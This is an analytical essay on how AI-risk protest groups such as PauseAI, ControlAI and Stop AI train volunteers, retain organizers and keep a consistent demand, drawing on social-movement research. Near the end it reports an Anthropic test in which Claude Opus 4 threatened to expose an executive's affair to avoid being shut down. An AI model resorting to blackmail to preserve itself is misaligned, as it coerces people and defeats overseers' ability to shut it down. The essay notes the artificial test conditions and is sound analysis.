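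In the study's simpler estimates, a group with eight core activists instead of four would have only about a third more participants. The gain was about a fifth when the researchers also accounted for differences in groups' programmes of activity. That figure may be too low, since core activists attract people partly by running more activities.

Leaders who had attended more training and who worked in close teams reported learning more skills, but all the measured factors together explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in what leaders said they had learned. Another paper from the same project, *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations* by Han, Andrews and colleagues, found that local units with more skilled and committed leaders had a greater political presence.

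Everyone answered the survey at roughly the same time, so it can't show what came first. Andrews and colleagues admit that a lively group has more people to draw core activists from, but they think organized activities must come first, because people can't join events that nobody has organized. That is plausible for hikes, but less so for a group that forms in the week after frightening news, when a crowd may arrive before anyone has planned any events.

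### Friends first, arguments later

Conviction seems to matter less in whether people join than campaigners tend to assume. In 1964 civil rights groups recruited mostly white students from northern universities to spend the summer in Mississippi registering black voters and teaching. White supremacists murdered three civil rights workers as the project began. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who took part and 241 who withdrew.

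The applicants who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants than those who didn't go. The two groups did not differ in strength of belief. Belief still mattered, because people who didn't care about civil rights were unlikely to apply. McAdam's comparison shows what got sincere applicants to go, and an AI-risk group with 200 applications a month is also likely to lose people between applying and taking part.

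The sociologist Ziad Munson found that some people join a movement before they share its beliefs. For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), he interviewed activists in the American anti-abortion movement. Many had no firm views on abortion before they got involved, and some had supported abortion rights. Typically, someone they knew brought them to an event at a time when their lives were changing, and their convictions developed as they took part. Activists may misremember their earlier views, and people who came for a friend's sake and soon dropped out are harder to find and interview. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that everyone at a first meeting already accepts the group's argument.

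That is mostly good news for AI-risk groups, because few people will study how developers train AI systems and why those systems might pursue unintended goals before deciding whether to come to a meeting. A newcomer can steward a march or book a hall in the first week and learn the argument from others over the following months. PauseAI's leaders cite McAdam and also Damon Centola, who found that people usually need to see several people they trust take a demanding or controversial step before they take it themselves. One well-made video may get a signature, but it probably won't get anyone to tell their colleagues that they are campaigning to halt AI.

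But a technical cause can't copy the anti-abortion movement in every respect. Somebody who joins that movement through a church will hear its moral case again in sermons and at home. The case about AI changes with each new generation of systems, and most newcomers have no institution outside the group that would teach it or correct their mistakes. If they learn it from a friend who learned it from another friend, errors can spread. A group can therefore let people help before they understand the issue, as long as it gives them some technical training before they speak for the group. PauseAI US requires volunteer leaders to already know about AI governance. That makes sense for someone who meets a legislator, but a group that required it of everyone would turn away the kind of people Munson met.

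### How PauseAI trains organizers

PauseAI's leaders call their method "recursive organizing". A chapter lead is supposed to teach other people to do the work instead of doing it for them, and to help the best of them become leads who teach others. PauseAI's leaders trace the idea to Ella Baker, who developed local leaders in the American civil rights movement, and cite Han's book.

According to an earlier version of PauseAI Global's description of its organization, the onboarding team offers each new volunteer a one-on-one call, then asks them to act with a local group, start one or join a central team. PauseAI also holds group welcome calls every fortnight, and asks the volunteers who host them for two to five hours a week for at least three months. If all 200 monthly applicants took up a half-hour personal call, the calls would take a hundred hours. That would use all the hours of five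 to twelve such volunteers, which PauseAI could manage in an ordinary month.

The first steps in PauseAI's guide to starting a local group are to set up a chat group, find a partner to share the work, and get training from one of the more than seventy organizations worldwide that offer it. A partner helps because, according to PauseAI's leaders, young groups sometimes ended because one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away.

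In Germany the founders get more help. A local leader may emerge among the volunteers, or the national chapter may find one through effective altruism and AI safety circles. A volunteer who works full-time on local groups then plans a first event with the local volunteers, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with other local groups, and the chapter starts tracking its results. The chapter suggests topics and actions for meetings if the group wants them, and steps in to keep it going if its leader has to leave. Volunteers can also try their own ideas, and other groups copy the ones that work.

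The method is much like what Han saw, in that newcomers run a real event with someone experienced there to help, and they keep some freedom afterwards. It depends heavily on a few people who can afford to volunteer full-time. Germany gained another full-time organizer in 2026, but if each visit and its preparation took a week, even two people could help found only about eight groups a month, and they would have no time to support existing groups.

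Organizers from different PauseAI chapters train together at PauseCon. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that about sixty people attended the first one, in London. PauseAI's leaders recall that some chapters had already been campaigning for half a year, while volunteers from newer ones still felt awkward talking to their families about AI. Attendees learned about advocacy, organizing and the technical side of AI governance, then handed out flyers and held a protest. The second PauseCon, in Brussels in February 2026, had two days of workshops followed by a public conference at the European Parliament.

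PauseAI credits the conferences with several later projects. After London, the German chapter collected signatures from about 150 professors, and one participant, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded the Brussels event. People who attended the Brussels event started the Belgian chapter and ran what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety events in Czechia that year. But people willing to travel abroad for a weekend of training are already unusually committed, so the conferences may have turned volunteers into organizers or just gathered people who would have done these things anyway. If a conference had more suitable applicants than places, PauseAI could learn more by choosing attendees by lot and comparing what those accepted and those turned away did over the next six months.

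PauseAI advertised a third conference for 5 and 6 September 2026. According to *PauseCon London ’26*, the programme included sessions on building and sustaining local chapters, admission was free, and participants could get three nights' accommodation. If the conference went ahead as planned, PauseAI trained these organizers about two weeks before the surge in sign-ups. The timing would have been lucky, but it was possible only because PauseAI had arranged the training before it knew it would need it.

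### Nobody has published a retention rate

No AI-risk group appears to have published how many of its volunteers stay. PauseAI probably could not have, because in mid-2026 it was still setting up a database to log its contacts with supporters. Its leaders say they got their first real participation numbers from its first email campaign using a new lobbying tool.

The closest available measure of volunteers' commitment is an estimate that Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, gave in a discussion under *One year of PauseAI UK*. He said about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month to work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. These estimates describe one moment before the September surge, so they don't show how many earlier volunteers had left. The chapter aims for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, counting anyone who gives five hours a month, including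 time at events. Miller put the chance of reaching this goal before AI transforms society at about 20 per cent with the chapter's current staff and funding, or 50 per cent with ten staff.

Starting from 20, the chapter would need about nine doublings to reach 10,000. If each doubling took seven months, as it has for the chapter's protests, that would take a little over five years. It would take less time if many of the 100 people who turn up already give five hours a month. The estimate assumes that volunteer numbers grow as fast as protest crowds, and nobody has reported whether they do.

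A group could easily measure retention by counting how many of the people who joined in September 2026 were active at all that December and the following September. It could also record how many were responsible by then for a task that other people relied on. The Sierra Club's elected leaders had been active for a median of seven years, but a survey of current leaders leaves out everyone who quit, so an AI-risk group can't use that figure to predict how long its newcomers will stay.

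### When newcomers outgrow the organizers

Real figures are lacking, but a simple model can show what training has to achieve. Suppose that in each training cycle, a share *q* of a group's organizers quit and each organizer trains an average of *g* new ones. The number of organizers then changes by a factor of (1 − *q* + *g*) per cycle. If one in ten quits and every ten organizers train three more, the factor is 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2. After six cycles, the group has about three times as many organizers as it began with (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99).

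That is fast growth for any volunteer group, but it would fall behind if the number of newcomers doubled every three cycles. If a cycle takes ten weeks, that is about the rate of growth PauseAI UK reports for its protests. After six cycles, the group would have four times as many newcomers but only three times as many organizers. The table starts with 20 organizers and 200 newcomers per cycle, and assumes that each organizer can spend 20 hours a cycle on newcomers.

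| Cycles completed | Organizers | Newcomers per cycle | Newcomers per organizer | Time for each newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 10 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 35 | 400 | 12 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 6 | 60 | 800 | 13 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 12 | 178 | 3,200 | 18 | 1 hour 7 minutes |

The decline in personal attention is easy to miss because it is slow and the group has more organizers than ever. The personal call gets shorter, then becomes a group call. If less attention means that fewer newcomers become organizers, the decline will reinforce itself. If *g* fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the number of organizers would grow by only 77 per cent in six cycles instead of tripling.

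To keep pace with the newcomers, the number of organizers would have to grow by 26 per cent per cycle. The group could achieve this by training more people, raising *g* to 0.36, or by losing fewer organizers, cutting *q* to 0.04. Both changes have the same effect in the formula, but in practice it is probably better to keep an experienced organizer than to replace one with a beginner, who needs help for a while before giving any. Noah Glusenkamp, writing in Stepick and colleagues' series, warns that organizers often give members emotional support without any training and can get overwhelmed. That risk must be high in a group whose newcomers have just come to believe that they and their children may die.

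The model also assumes that suitable people never run out. PauseAI's leaders accept that recursive organizing would slow down as it ran out of recruits, but they think that is a long way off because many people are worried and few of them are organized. However, David Karpf, a political scientist and former Sierra Club board member who also contributed to the series, suspects that potential leaders, like donors, are in limited supply. PauseAI US, Humans in Control and the older climate groups are all looking for Americans with spare evenings and the patience to run a team, so they could run short of leaders well before they run short of supporters.

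### A surge after a news event

Growth is rarely as smooth as it is in the table. Suppose a frightening event brings in 8,000 newcomers at the sixth cycle instead of 800. The 60 organizers then have about nine minutes for each newcomer. If they try to speak to everyone anyway and the strain makes three in ten quit, the number of organizers stops growing just when the group needs more of them.

PauseAI UK's plans depend on a surge larger than that. In one of its scenarios, an AI catastrophe short of extinction brings a million people to a march in Westminster. The reader who asked about volunteers calculated that steady doubling would produce about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, a hundredth of that crowd. The reader multiplied a 50 per cent chance that the doubling continues by 10 per cent for the catastrophe and 10 per cent for the government's response, and put the scenario's likelihood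 at roughly 0.5 per cent. Miller objected that the last two aren't independent, since a government would be much more likely to act after a catastrophe. He also put the chance of the catastrophe nearer 30 per cent. However likely the scenario is, a chapter that had trained only enough people for 10,000 marchers would not be ready for a million.

A surge is also the best chance a group gets to find new leaders. If one per cent of the 8,000 became organizers, the group would gain 80, compared with the 18 it would normally train in that cycle. So its 60 organizers should give more time to newcomers who show initiative. They could send everyone a small task, such as inviting five friends to talk about AI at home, and then ring the people who did it. Han's third experiment suggests beginning the call by asking how the evening went.

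An Australian campaign shows that small group conversations can be a good start. In 2013, according to the Commons Library, supporters of an independent candidate in the rural electorate of Indi held around fifty "kitchen table conversations" with almost 500 residents. They recruited most of the participants by asking people they knew. Volunteers who signed a short statement of values could then campaign more or less as they liked, and their candidate won the seat. At ten people per conversation, a group with 8,000 newcomers would need 800 hosts. Most hosts would therefore have to be newcomers, and they would need a clear guide and someone to call with questions. The group would also have to vet people before giving them a leading role or access to members' details.

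Cushman observes that when many volunteers join at once, leaders must decide whether to trust other people with real responsibility. This decision is harder for an AI-risk group than for most. If 80 beginners join 60 experienced organizers, most of the people teaching the next wave will have learned the argument only weeks earlier. The group could pair each beginner with someone who joined before the surge, and have beginners run events before they train anyone else.

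### If there isn't much time

Some campaigners think groups may not have time to train people this carefully. If dangerous AI could arrive within a year or two, a group that focuses on coaching beginners may produce excellent organizers too late to influence the key decisions. These campaigners would rather get as many people as possible to write to their representatives now. ControlAI's staff-led campaigns fit that reasoning, and even Humans in Control worries about growing too slowly.

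The model gives a rough idea of how much time training needs. Suppose two groups each start with 20 organizers, and an organizer who only mobilizes can bring ten people to an action in each ten-week cycle. The first group does no training, so it brings out 200 people in the first cycle but loses a tenth of its organizers every cycle. The second spends 30 per cent of its time on training, so it brings out only 140 people in the first cycle, but its number of organizers grows by a fifth every cycle.

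In the third cycle the second group brings out 202 people, against 162 for the first. By the end of the fourth, about nine months after the start, it has brought out more people in total than the first. If replacing everyone who quit took the first group no time, the second group's total would take about a year to catch up. If training took half the organizers' time instead of 30 per cent, catching up would take about fourteen months.

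These figures are invented, and one assumption behind them, that new organizers are as good as old ones, favours training. But they suggest that the objection is right only when time is very short. A group that expects a decisive vote in three months should have everyone making calls. A group that wants to influence the American presidential primaries in early 2028 has more than a year from December 2026, which is about enough to make up for the time spent on training.

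Barack Obama's presidential campaigns are the largest modern example of quick growth through volunteer leaders. Han told Good Authority that 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighbourhood teams, which brought 2.2 million volunteers into the 2012 campaign. Central staff could not have instructed that many people themselves. But Obama's campaign had paid staff, a famous candidate and the experience of 2008, and its volunteers knew when their work would end. An AI-risk group has a few paid staff but none of the other advantages, so it can't expect to grow as fast.

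Organizing also costs more than sending emails, and donors may lose patience with it. In the early 2000s, Karpf chaired a Sierra Club programme that paid for organizers in the twenty most promising places its chapters proposed. The programme met its goals and the chapters liked it, but the club closed it after a few years because the handful of large donors funding it were less enthusiastic. PauseAI's free conferences could lose funding for the same reason. The phone calls after a rally cost almost nothing, and a chapter could start this week.

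## Keeping one demand across chapters and coalitions

A newcomer who gets one of those phone calls will soon ask what the group wants, and the answer depends on which group is calling. PauseAI, Stop AI, ControlAI and the organizers of the October walkout all talk about halting AI, but they want to stop different things for different lengths of time, so a law that satisfied one could leave the others still protesting.

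### Five demands, word by word

PauseAI asks governments to sign a treaty for "a pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", lasting "until we know how to build them safely" and keep them under democratic control. In September 2025, it stopped calling the pause "temporary" because some readers took the word as a prediction that the wait would be short. It told the roughly 700 people who had already signed that they could withdraw their names.

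PauseAI has also changed its position on whether a country should act alone, which matters more to a legislator. In an older proposal, PauseAI (2024) wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States and California. It added that countries wouldn't keep the measure in place for long unless others joined them. By mid-2026 PauseAI's leaders were describing their demand as "never a unilateral pause". An American senator who read both statements couldn't tell whether to introduce a bill now or wait for negotiations.

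Stop AI wants a "permanent global ban" on artificial superintelligence, according to a post pinned to its Bluesky account in January 2026. Its longer proposal, as of September 2025, goes much further. Governments would destroy every existing general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They would eventually outlaw any neural network whose training took more than 10¹² calculations. An ordinary laptop can do that many in under a minute, so the limit would cover almost every neural network in use, including many that nobody considers dangerous.

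ControlAI words its demand differently for different audiences. On its home page, it calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. In Britain, its *Campaign Statement* asks the government only to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed it, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* The milder wording probably made signing easier, but signing it doesn't commit anyone to supporting a prohibition.

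ControlAI's German statement is stronger than the British one and calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. One copy of the German text names Canada as the country that should negotiate this regime, presumably a leftover from another national version. A central office can quickly spread one demand across several countries, along with any mistakes in the text.

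The walkout's demand, "Freeze AI Now", is the shortest of the five. It doesn't specify which AI should be frozen, for how long, or who decides when the freeze ends. Irreplaceable pairs it with the principle that "the people", not technology executives, should determine the future of AI. KQED described the aim as a pause that would give the public and Congress time to set guardrails.

Pull the Plug makes the mildest demand, although its name sounds the most drastic. It wants to pull the plug on "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI", and its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for "greater democratic oversight and regulation".

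### What a legislator would have to do

| Group | What would stop | When it could restart | What a legislator would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | When people know how to build them safely and control them democratically | Press the government to negotiate a treaty, then vote to ratify and enforce it |
| Stop AI | Development of AI smarter than humans; under the 2025 proposal, most of today's generative AI too | Never | Ban the research and, under the 2025 proposal, order companies to destroy their models |
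| Irreplaceable | AI development in the United States | When the public and Congress have set rules, in KQED's account | Pass a national moratorium, after deciding what it covers |
| ControlAI | Superintelligent AI; under the British statement, nothing necessarily | No end date for the prohibition | Vote for binding rules in Britain, or for a ban and an international agreement |
| Pull the Plug | Nothing, unless citizens choose it | Citizens would decide | Fund binding citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions |

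All five groups want to take decisions about AI away from the companies that build it, and four of them want some kind of development to stop. But Stop AI demands only a permanent ban, which PauseAI's charter rules out. ControlAI's prohibition would let companies keep training larger models until somebody decided that the next one would count as superintelligent, while PauseAI would halt them well before that point. And if a citizens' assembly voted to continue development, that would meet Pull the Plug's demand but not PauseAI's.

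Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "PAUSE" on advanced AI and a "BAN" on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would turn both slogans into law. A new federal agency would enforce the ban, and courts could dissolve companies that broke it and send people to prison for up to twenty years. The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

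In his post, Sanders described superintelligence as an artificial mind "smarter than any human", but the bill's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that could do most office work about as well as a competent adult would fall under the bill's ban but not under the post's description. The pause would also end once the agency had rules and a review process running, even if nobody yet knew how to make the systems safe. In that case, the law would include the pause PauseAI asks for but not its condition for ending it.

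Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. ControlAI's British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, is also unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that these very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time.

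Even people who sign the same text can disagree about what it asks for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but told The Decoder that it wasn't "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That flexibility helps to collect famous signatures, but it also gives a politician who wants to do very little a respectable interpretation to justify it.

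### Why unity impresses politicians

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004) that protesters impress the public and the authorities by displaying four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Sober clothes and clergy or mothers with children in the crowd suggest worthiness. Matching banners and shared chants suggest unity, and a full square or a long petition shows numbers. Marching through freezing rain or risking arrest shows commitment. Tilly thought that strength in one quality could partly make up for weakness in another, so a small group can still matter if it is united and committed.

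The political scientists Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested how protests affect elected politicians in Belgium's national and regional parliaments. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), they showed the politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited so that the protesters appeared more or less worthy, united, numerous and committed. They then asked how important the issue was, what position the politicians took on it and what they intended to do about it. All three answers varied with the version the politicians had seen, and the protesters' numbers and unity had the largest effects.

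The politicians' existing opinions also strongly influenced their answers. But the researchers found no evidence that the protest worked better on politicians who already sympathized with it. That is encouraging for a group that needs votes from more than one party.

The experiment shows that unity can persuade politicians, because the researchers decided which of them saw a united crowd. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether anyone votes differently. The researchers could also vary numbers and unity separately, which a coalition usually can't do because each new partner brings both more marchers and another set of placards. The experiment doesn't show how many extra marchers would make up for a muddled demand.

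The members of a coalition don't need to be alike, though. In *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), Wouters ran similar experiments with citizens and added the diversity of the protesters to Tilly's list. Citizens responded more favourably to protests that combined diversity with the other qualities. Nurses, students and retired engineers making the same demand may therefore impress people more than a thousand software developers would.

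PauseAI's leaders cite Tilly too. They expect most supporters to contribute numbers, commitment and a consistent message, while experienced volunteers who meet politicians supply the worthiness. If they are right, PauseAI can accept many clumsy letters, as long as they all ask for the same thing.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The closest precedent is the American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, the source of the October walkout's slogan. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) traces the campaign to a four-page manifesto by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student. Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

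Earlier campaigns had mostly opposed a single weapon. Forsberg thought the public avoided these campaigns because they involved technical arguments and asked one side to disarm alone. People could understand a freeze on both sides without expertise, and nobody could fairly call it surrender. In 1980 local activists put it on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts that Ronald Reagan carried, and 59 per cent of voters approved it. Later ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. On 12 June 1982 an estimated million people marched to Central Park in New York.

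Lovely describes a coalition of retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions, pacifists and Catholic bishops. They could stay together because they only had to agree on the freeze. The demand was simple but precise, because Forsberg had specified which activities would stop and which governments would stop them.

Politicians then made the demand vaguer. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that asked the two superpowers to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, whereas Forsberg had asked them simply to stop. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes that August. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but only after adding a clause under which the freeze would lapse if arms reductions didn't follow within a set period. The resolution wasn't binding, and the Senate never passed it. About three weeks after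 the House vote, dozens of members who had supported the resolution voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile.

A member of Congress could therefore satisfy the movement and support the arms programme in the same month. The campaign had won acceptance for the word "freeze" but no longer controlled what it meant. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the political scientist David Meyer describes how institutional politics absorbed the movement as moderate politicians took up its cause.

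The US and Soviet governments never adopted the nuclear freeze, though they agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Irreplaceable gives a happier account, in which experts called the freeze naive, a million people marched, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for the later treaties.

The nuclear freeze is also limited as a practical precedent, because a freeze on AI has to be defined in more detail. Governments owned the missiles and could count each other's from satellites. Private companies own the most advanced AI, millions of people use it, and a better training method can make it more capable without changing anything a satellite could see.

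### Arguments inside the disarmament movement

The peace groups also argued among themselves. The sociologist Robert Benford studied them from the inside and sorted their quarrels into three kinds in *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993). A frame is an account of what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. Diagnostic disputes were about the problem and its causes, prognostic disputes were about the remedy, and frame resonance disputes were about how to present the case so that other people would respond.

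Benford found that such disputes could both damage and help the movement. This makes sense, because an argument can exhaust a group or force it to work out what it believes. His study covered one movement and relied on a single close observer, so it is better for identifying the kinds of dispute than for predicting their results.

AI-risk groups have all three kinds of dispute. Disagreement over whether the danger is real or is partly the companies' own marketing is diagnostic, and disagreement over whether to demand a pause or a permanent ban is prognostic. A chapter that argues over whether its leaflet should open with jobs or extinction is having a resonance dispute, which is usually the easiest kind to live with because both leaflets can end with the same request. A coalition can also survive disagreement about the diagnosis, as the Freeze did, but it is much harder to campaign together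 without agreeing on the remedy.

### Three broad AI campaigns

PauseAI organized the London march of February 2026 with groups that focus on present-day harms. The marchers walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta and ended with a citizens' assembly. PauseAI says that people worried about current harms came to support a pause there "of their own accord". If this were true, it would mean that a group can recruit broadly and still end up with one demand.

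PauseAI wanted this result and has published no count of opinions before and after. The marchers who stayed for an assembly at the end of a long walk were probably the ones most open to its arguments, and others may have gone home. Whatever individuals concluded that day, the demand didn't spread to the whole British campaign. Pull the Plug did not ask for a pause when it invited people to its December march.

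A show of hands would be easy. If the organizers asked people to write down their main demand when they arrived and again when they left, they could tell whether people had changed their minds or those who disagreed had left early.

PauseAI has more control over the campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", which it runs through its own chapters. The French chapter has done the most with it. PauseAI's leaders report a survey that Le Monde covered, demonstrations in three cities, six partner organizations, more than seventy personal testimonies and an estimated thousand or more emails to decision-makers. That is decent activity for a small chapter, but these figures don't measure how many people who came because they were worried about their jobs went on to support the pause.

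In a preview copy of the campaign page, PauseAI invites readers to share their concerns and so add their voice to a "public record of people calling for a pause". An illustrator who writes only about lost commissions might end up in that record without having called for a pause, so the record could hide how many contributors support one. PauseAI could fix this by adding a separate box for people to tick if they do. The list of supporters would be shorter, but a sceptical politician who rang ten people on it would hear the same demand from each.

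The October walkout was the broadest of the three, with partners including National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch, Gen-Z for Change and the consumer group Public Citizen. Irreplaceable put their concerns into one sentence, a refusal to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. The Freeze likewise gathered many grievances behind one demand. Greg Casar, the bill's House sponsor, argues similarly. He named the main risks as "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction" in an interview with Wright (2026) for *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*

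But the demand was already becoming vague on the day of the walkout. KQED reported that activists wanted a pause and also wanted Congress to introduce "more meaningful regulations", which Congress could do without a pause. One sign in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", which could equally support a freeze, a citizens' assembly or an antitrust case. Politicians took about two years to loosen the nuclear freeze demand, but "Freeze AI" was loose from the start.

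The vagueness was useful because a nurses' union and a climate group might never have agreed on a training threshold in the weeks between Irreplaceable's launch in August and the walkout. A coalition in that position could still agree, before it prints anything, on one sentence that names the activity that must stop, who must stop it, and the condition for starting again. Partners could add their own reasons but not another demand, at least at joint events. Some would refuse to sign, and it is better to learn that on a planning call than from a legislator who has met them separately.

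### When the companies ask to slow down

In 2026 some of the people building the most powerful AI began to use the protesters' language. In late July the statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government help to build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. Its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities.

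In Tilly's terms, these statements lent campaigners worthiness from outside the movement. A volunteer who tells a neighbour that AI might kill everyone sounds less eccentric when company leaders express similar fears, and Irreplaceable put quotations from Amodei and from OpenAI's Sam Altman near the top of its walkout page. The statements also made it less politically risky for politicians to support the campaigners' demands. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, and Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate, backed a pause in September, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026).

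But they made the demand harder to keep clear. Building tools for a possible slowdown is not the same as slowing down. A government could fund the tools, announce that it had acted on the industry's own warning and let every training run continue. Like the diluted freeze resolution, this would be difficult to oppose, because a pause would need those tools too.

Some potential allies also distrust a warning because of who gives it. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) describes how many on the American left dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. The article rejects that conclusion and treats the danger as real. But an activist who hears the same warning from a protester and a billionaire may reasonably wonder whether one is working for the other.

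The digital rights group Fight for the Future tried to separate the warning about AI from the people giving it. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, argues that the public can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself but should believe that its technology is dangerous. Greer wants strict regulation, with advice from independent experts and the communities most affected, and warns Congress not to do "whatever the AI bros tell them to".

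An AI-risk group could use almost all of that argument, which lets a speaker quote Amodei on the danger without accepting his remedy. But Fight for the Future also wants rules that don't undermine open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to use and modify, while Stop AI's 2025 proposal would ban the open release of large models. PauseAI's treaty would also cause friction, because a pause on training the most powerful systems would have to bind open-source developers too. The groups could campaign together on corporate accountability, but they would have trouble drafting a joint bill.

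It is hard to tell how much the executives' words added to the autumn's growth, because Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, four days before Amodei's post, and the hacking by AI agents was in the news at the same time.

### Which messages persuade

Most poll respondents support almost every version of the demand, so polls are a poor guide to choosing one. In the American poll that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 80 per cent of voters preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and corporate accountability, while 10 per cent preferred fast and lightly regulated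 development. The second poll's question combined several popular ideas in one option, so the result can't show which of them people liked.

Survey experiments are more useful, because researchers show different messages to randomly chosen people and compare the responses. The largest relevant study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. Across three experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

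This is good evidence against the common fear within coalitions that talk of extinction will crowd out other causes. It also gives some support to PauseAI's decision to start conversations with jobs, which is closer to what people already worry about. But reading a headline is a weak test of a campaign, and the researchers measured only concern, not whether anyone would back a pause, write to a representative or come to a meeting.

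No published experiment appears to have compared the groups' actual demands, but one would be fairly cheap to run. A group could show each person one of three sentences, asking for a pause, a freeze or a permanent ban, and then ask whether they would support a candidate who promised it. If support is around half, detecting a five-point difference between two wordings takes roughly 1,600 people for each, or 4,800 for all three. The group should also ask people to describe in their own words what the law would do, because a five-point lead isn't worth having if half the supporters think the wording means labels on AI-generated pictures.

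## Keeping technical claims accurate

A clear demand needs supporting facts, and a fact about AI has usually passed through several people before it reaches a placard. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's researchers let AI models run a fictional company's email system. Each model could read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such blackmail in ordinary use.

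The slogan "AI blackmails engineers" fits on a placard, but it leaves out the test conditions and presents a test result as a real event. People simplify surveys in a similar way when half the respondents give a probability of ten per cent or more and they report that figure as what "scientists say".

### What survives ten conversations

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) measured how much of a warning people lose as they pass it on. They set up 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in a chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles on the benefits and suspected harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical used in soap. That person discussed triclosan with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and followed 61 pieces of information down the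 chains.

In the chain described most fully, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all of them distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, the losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about one piece in five per retelling. The topics also diverged between chains, with one group ending up talking about Greenpeace protests and another about breastfeeding.

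The sense of danger lasted much better than the facts. Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones, and listeners shifted their opinions towards the tone of what they heard. Computer simulations based on the results showed that groups of like-minded people, which would include a chapter of people who already fear AI, could turn even a balanced message into an extreme one.

The participants had no particular reason to get the facts right, and nearly all of them had never heard of triclosan, so committed volunteers might do better. People also don't always exaggerate danger. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, true warnings spread further than false reassurances, but only after the first round. Players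 in a repeated game can learn from earlier disasters, which nobody can do with human extinction.

The more times a claim is retold, the more likely it is to lose its qualifications. Suppose each person who repeats a claim has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a qualification such as "in a test". The qualification then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving two retellings (0.9²) and about a 59 per cent chance of surviving five (0.9⁵). If the claim needs three such qualifications and people drop them independently, the chance that all three survive five retellings is only about 21 per cent.

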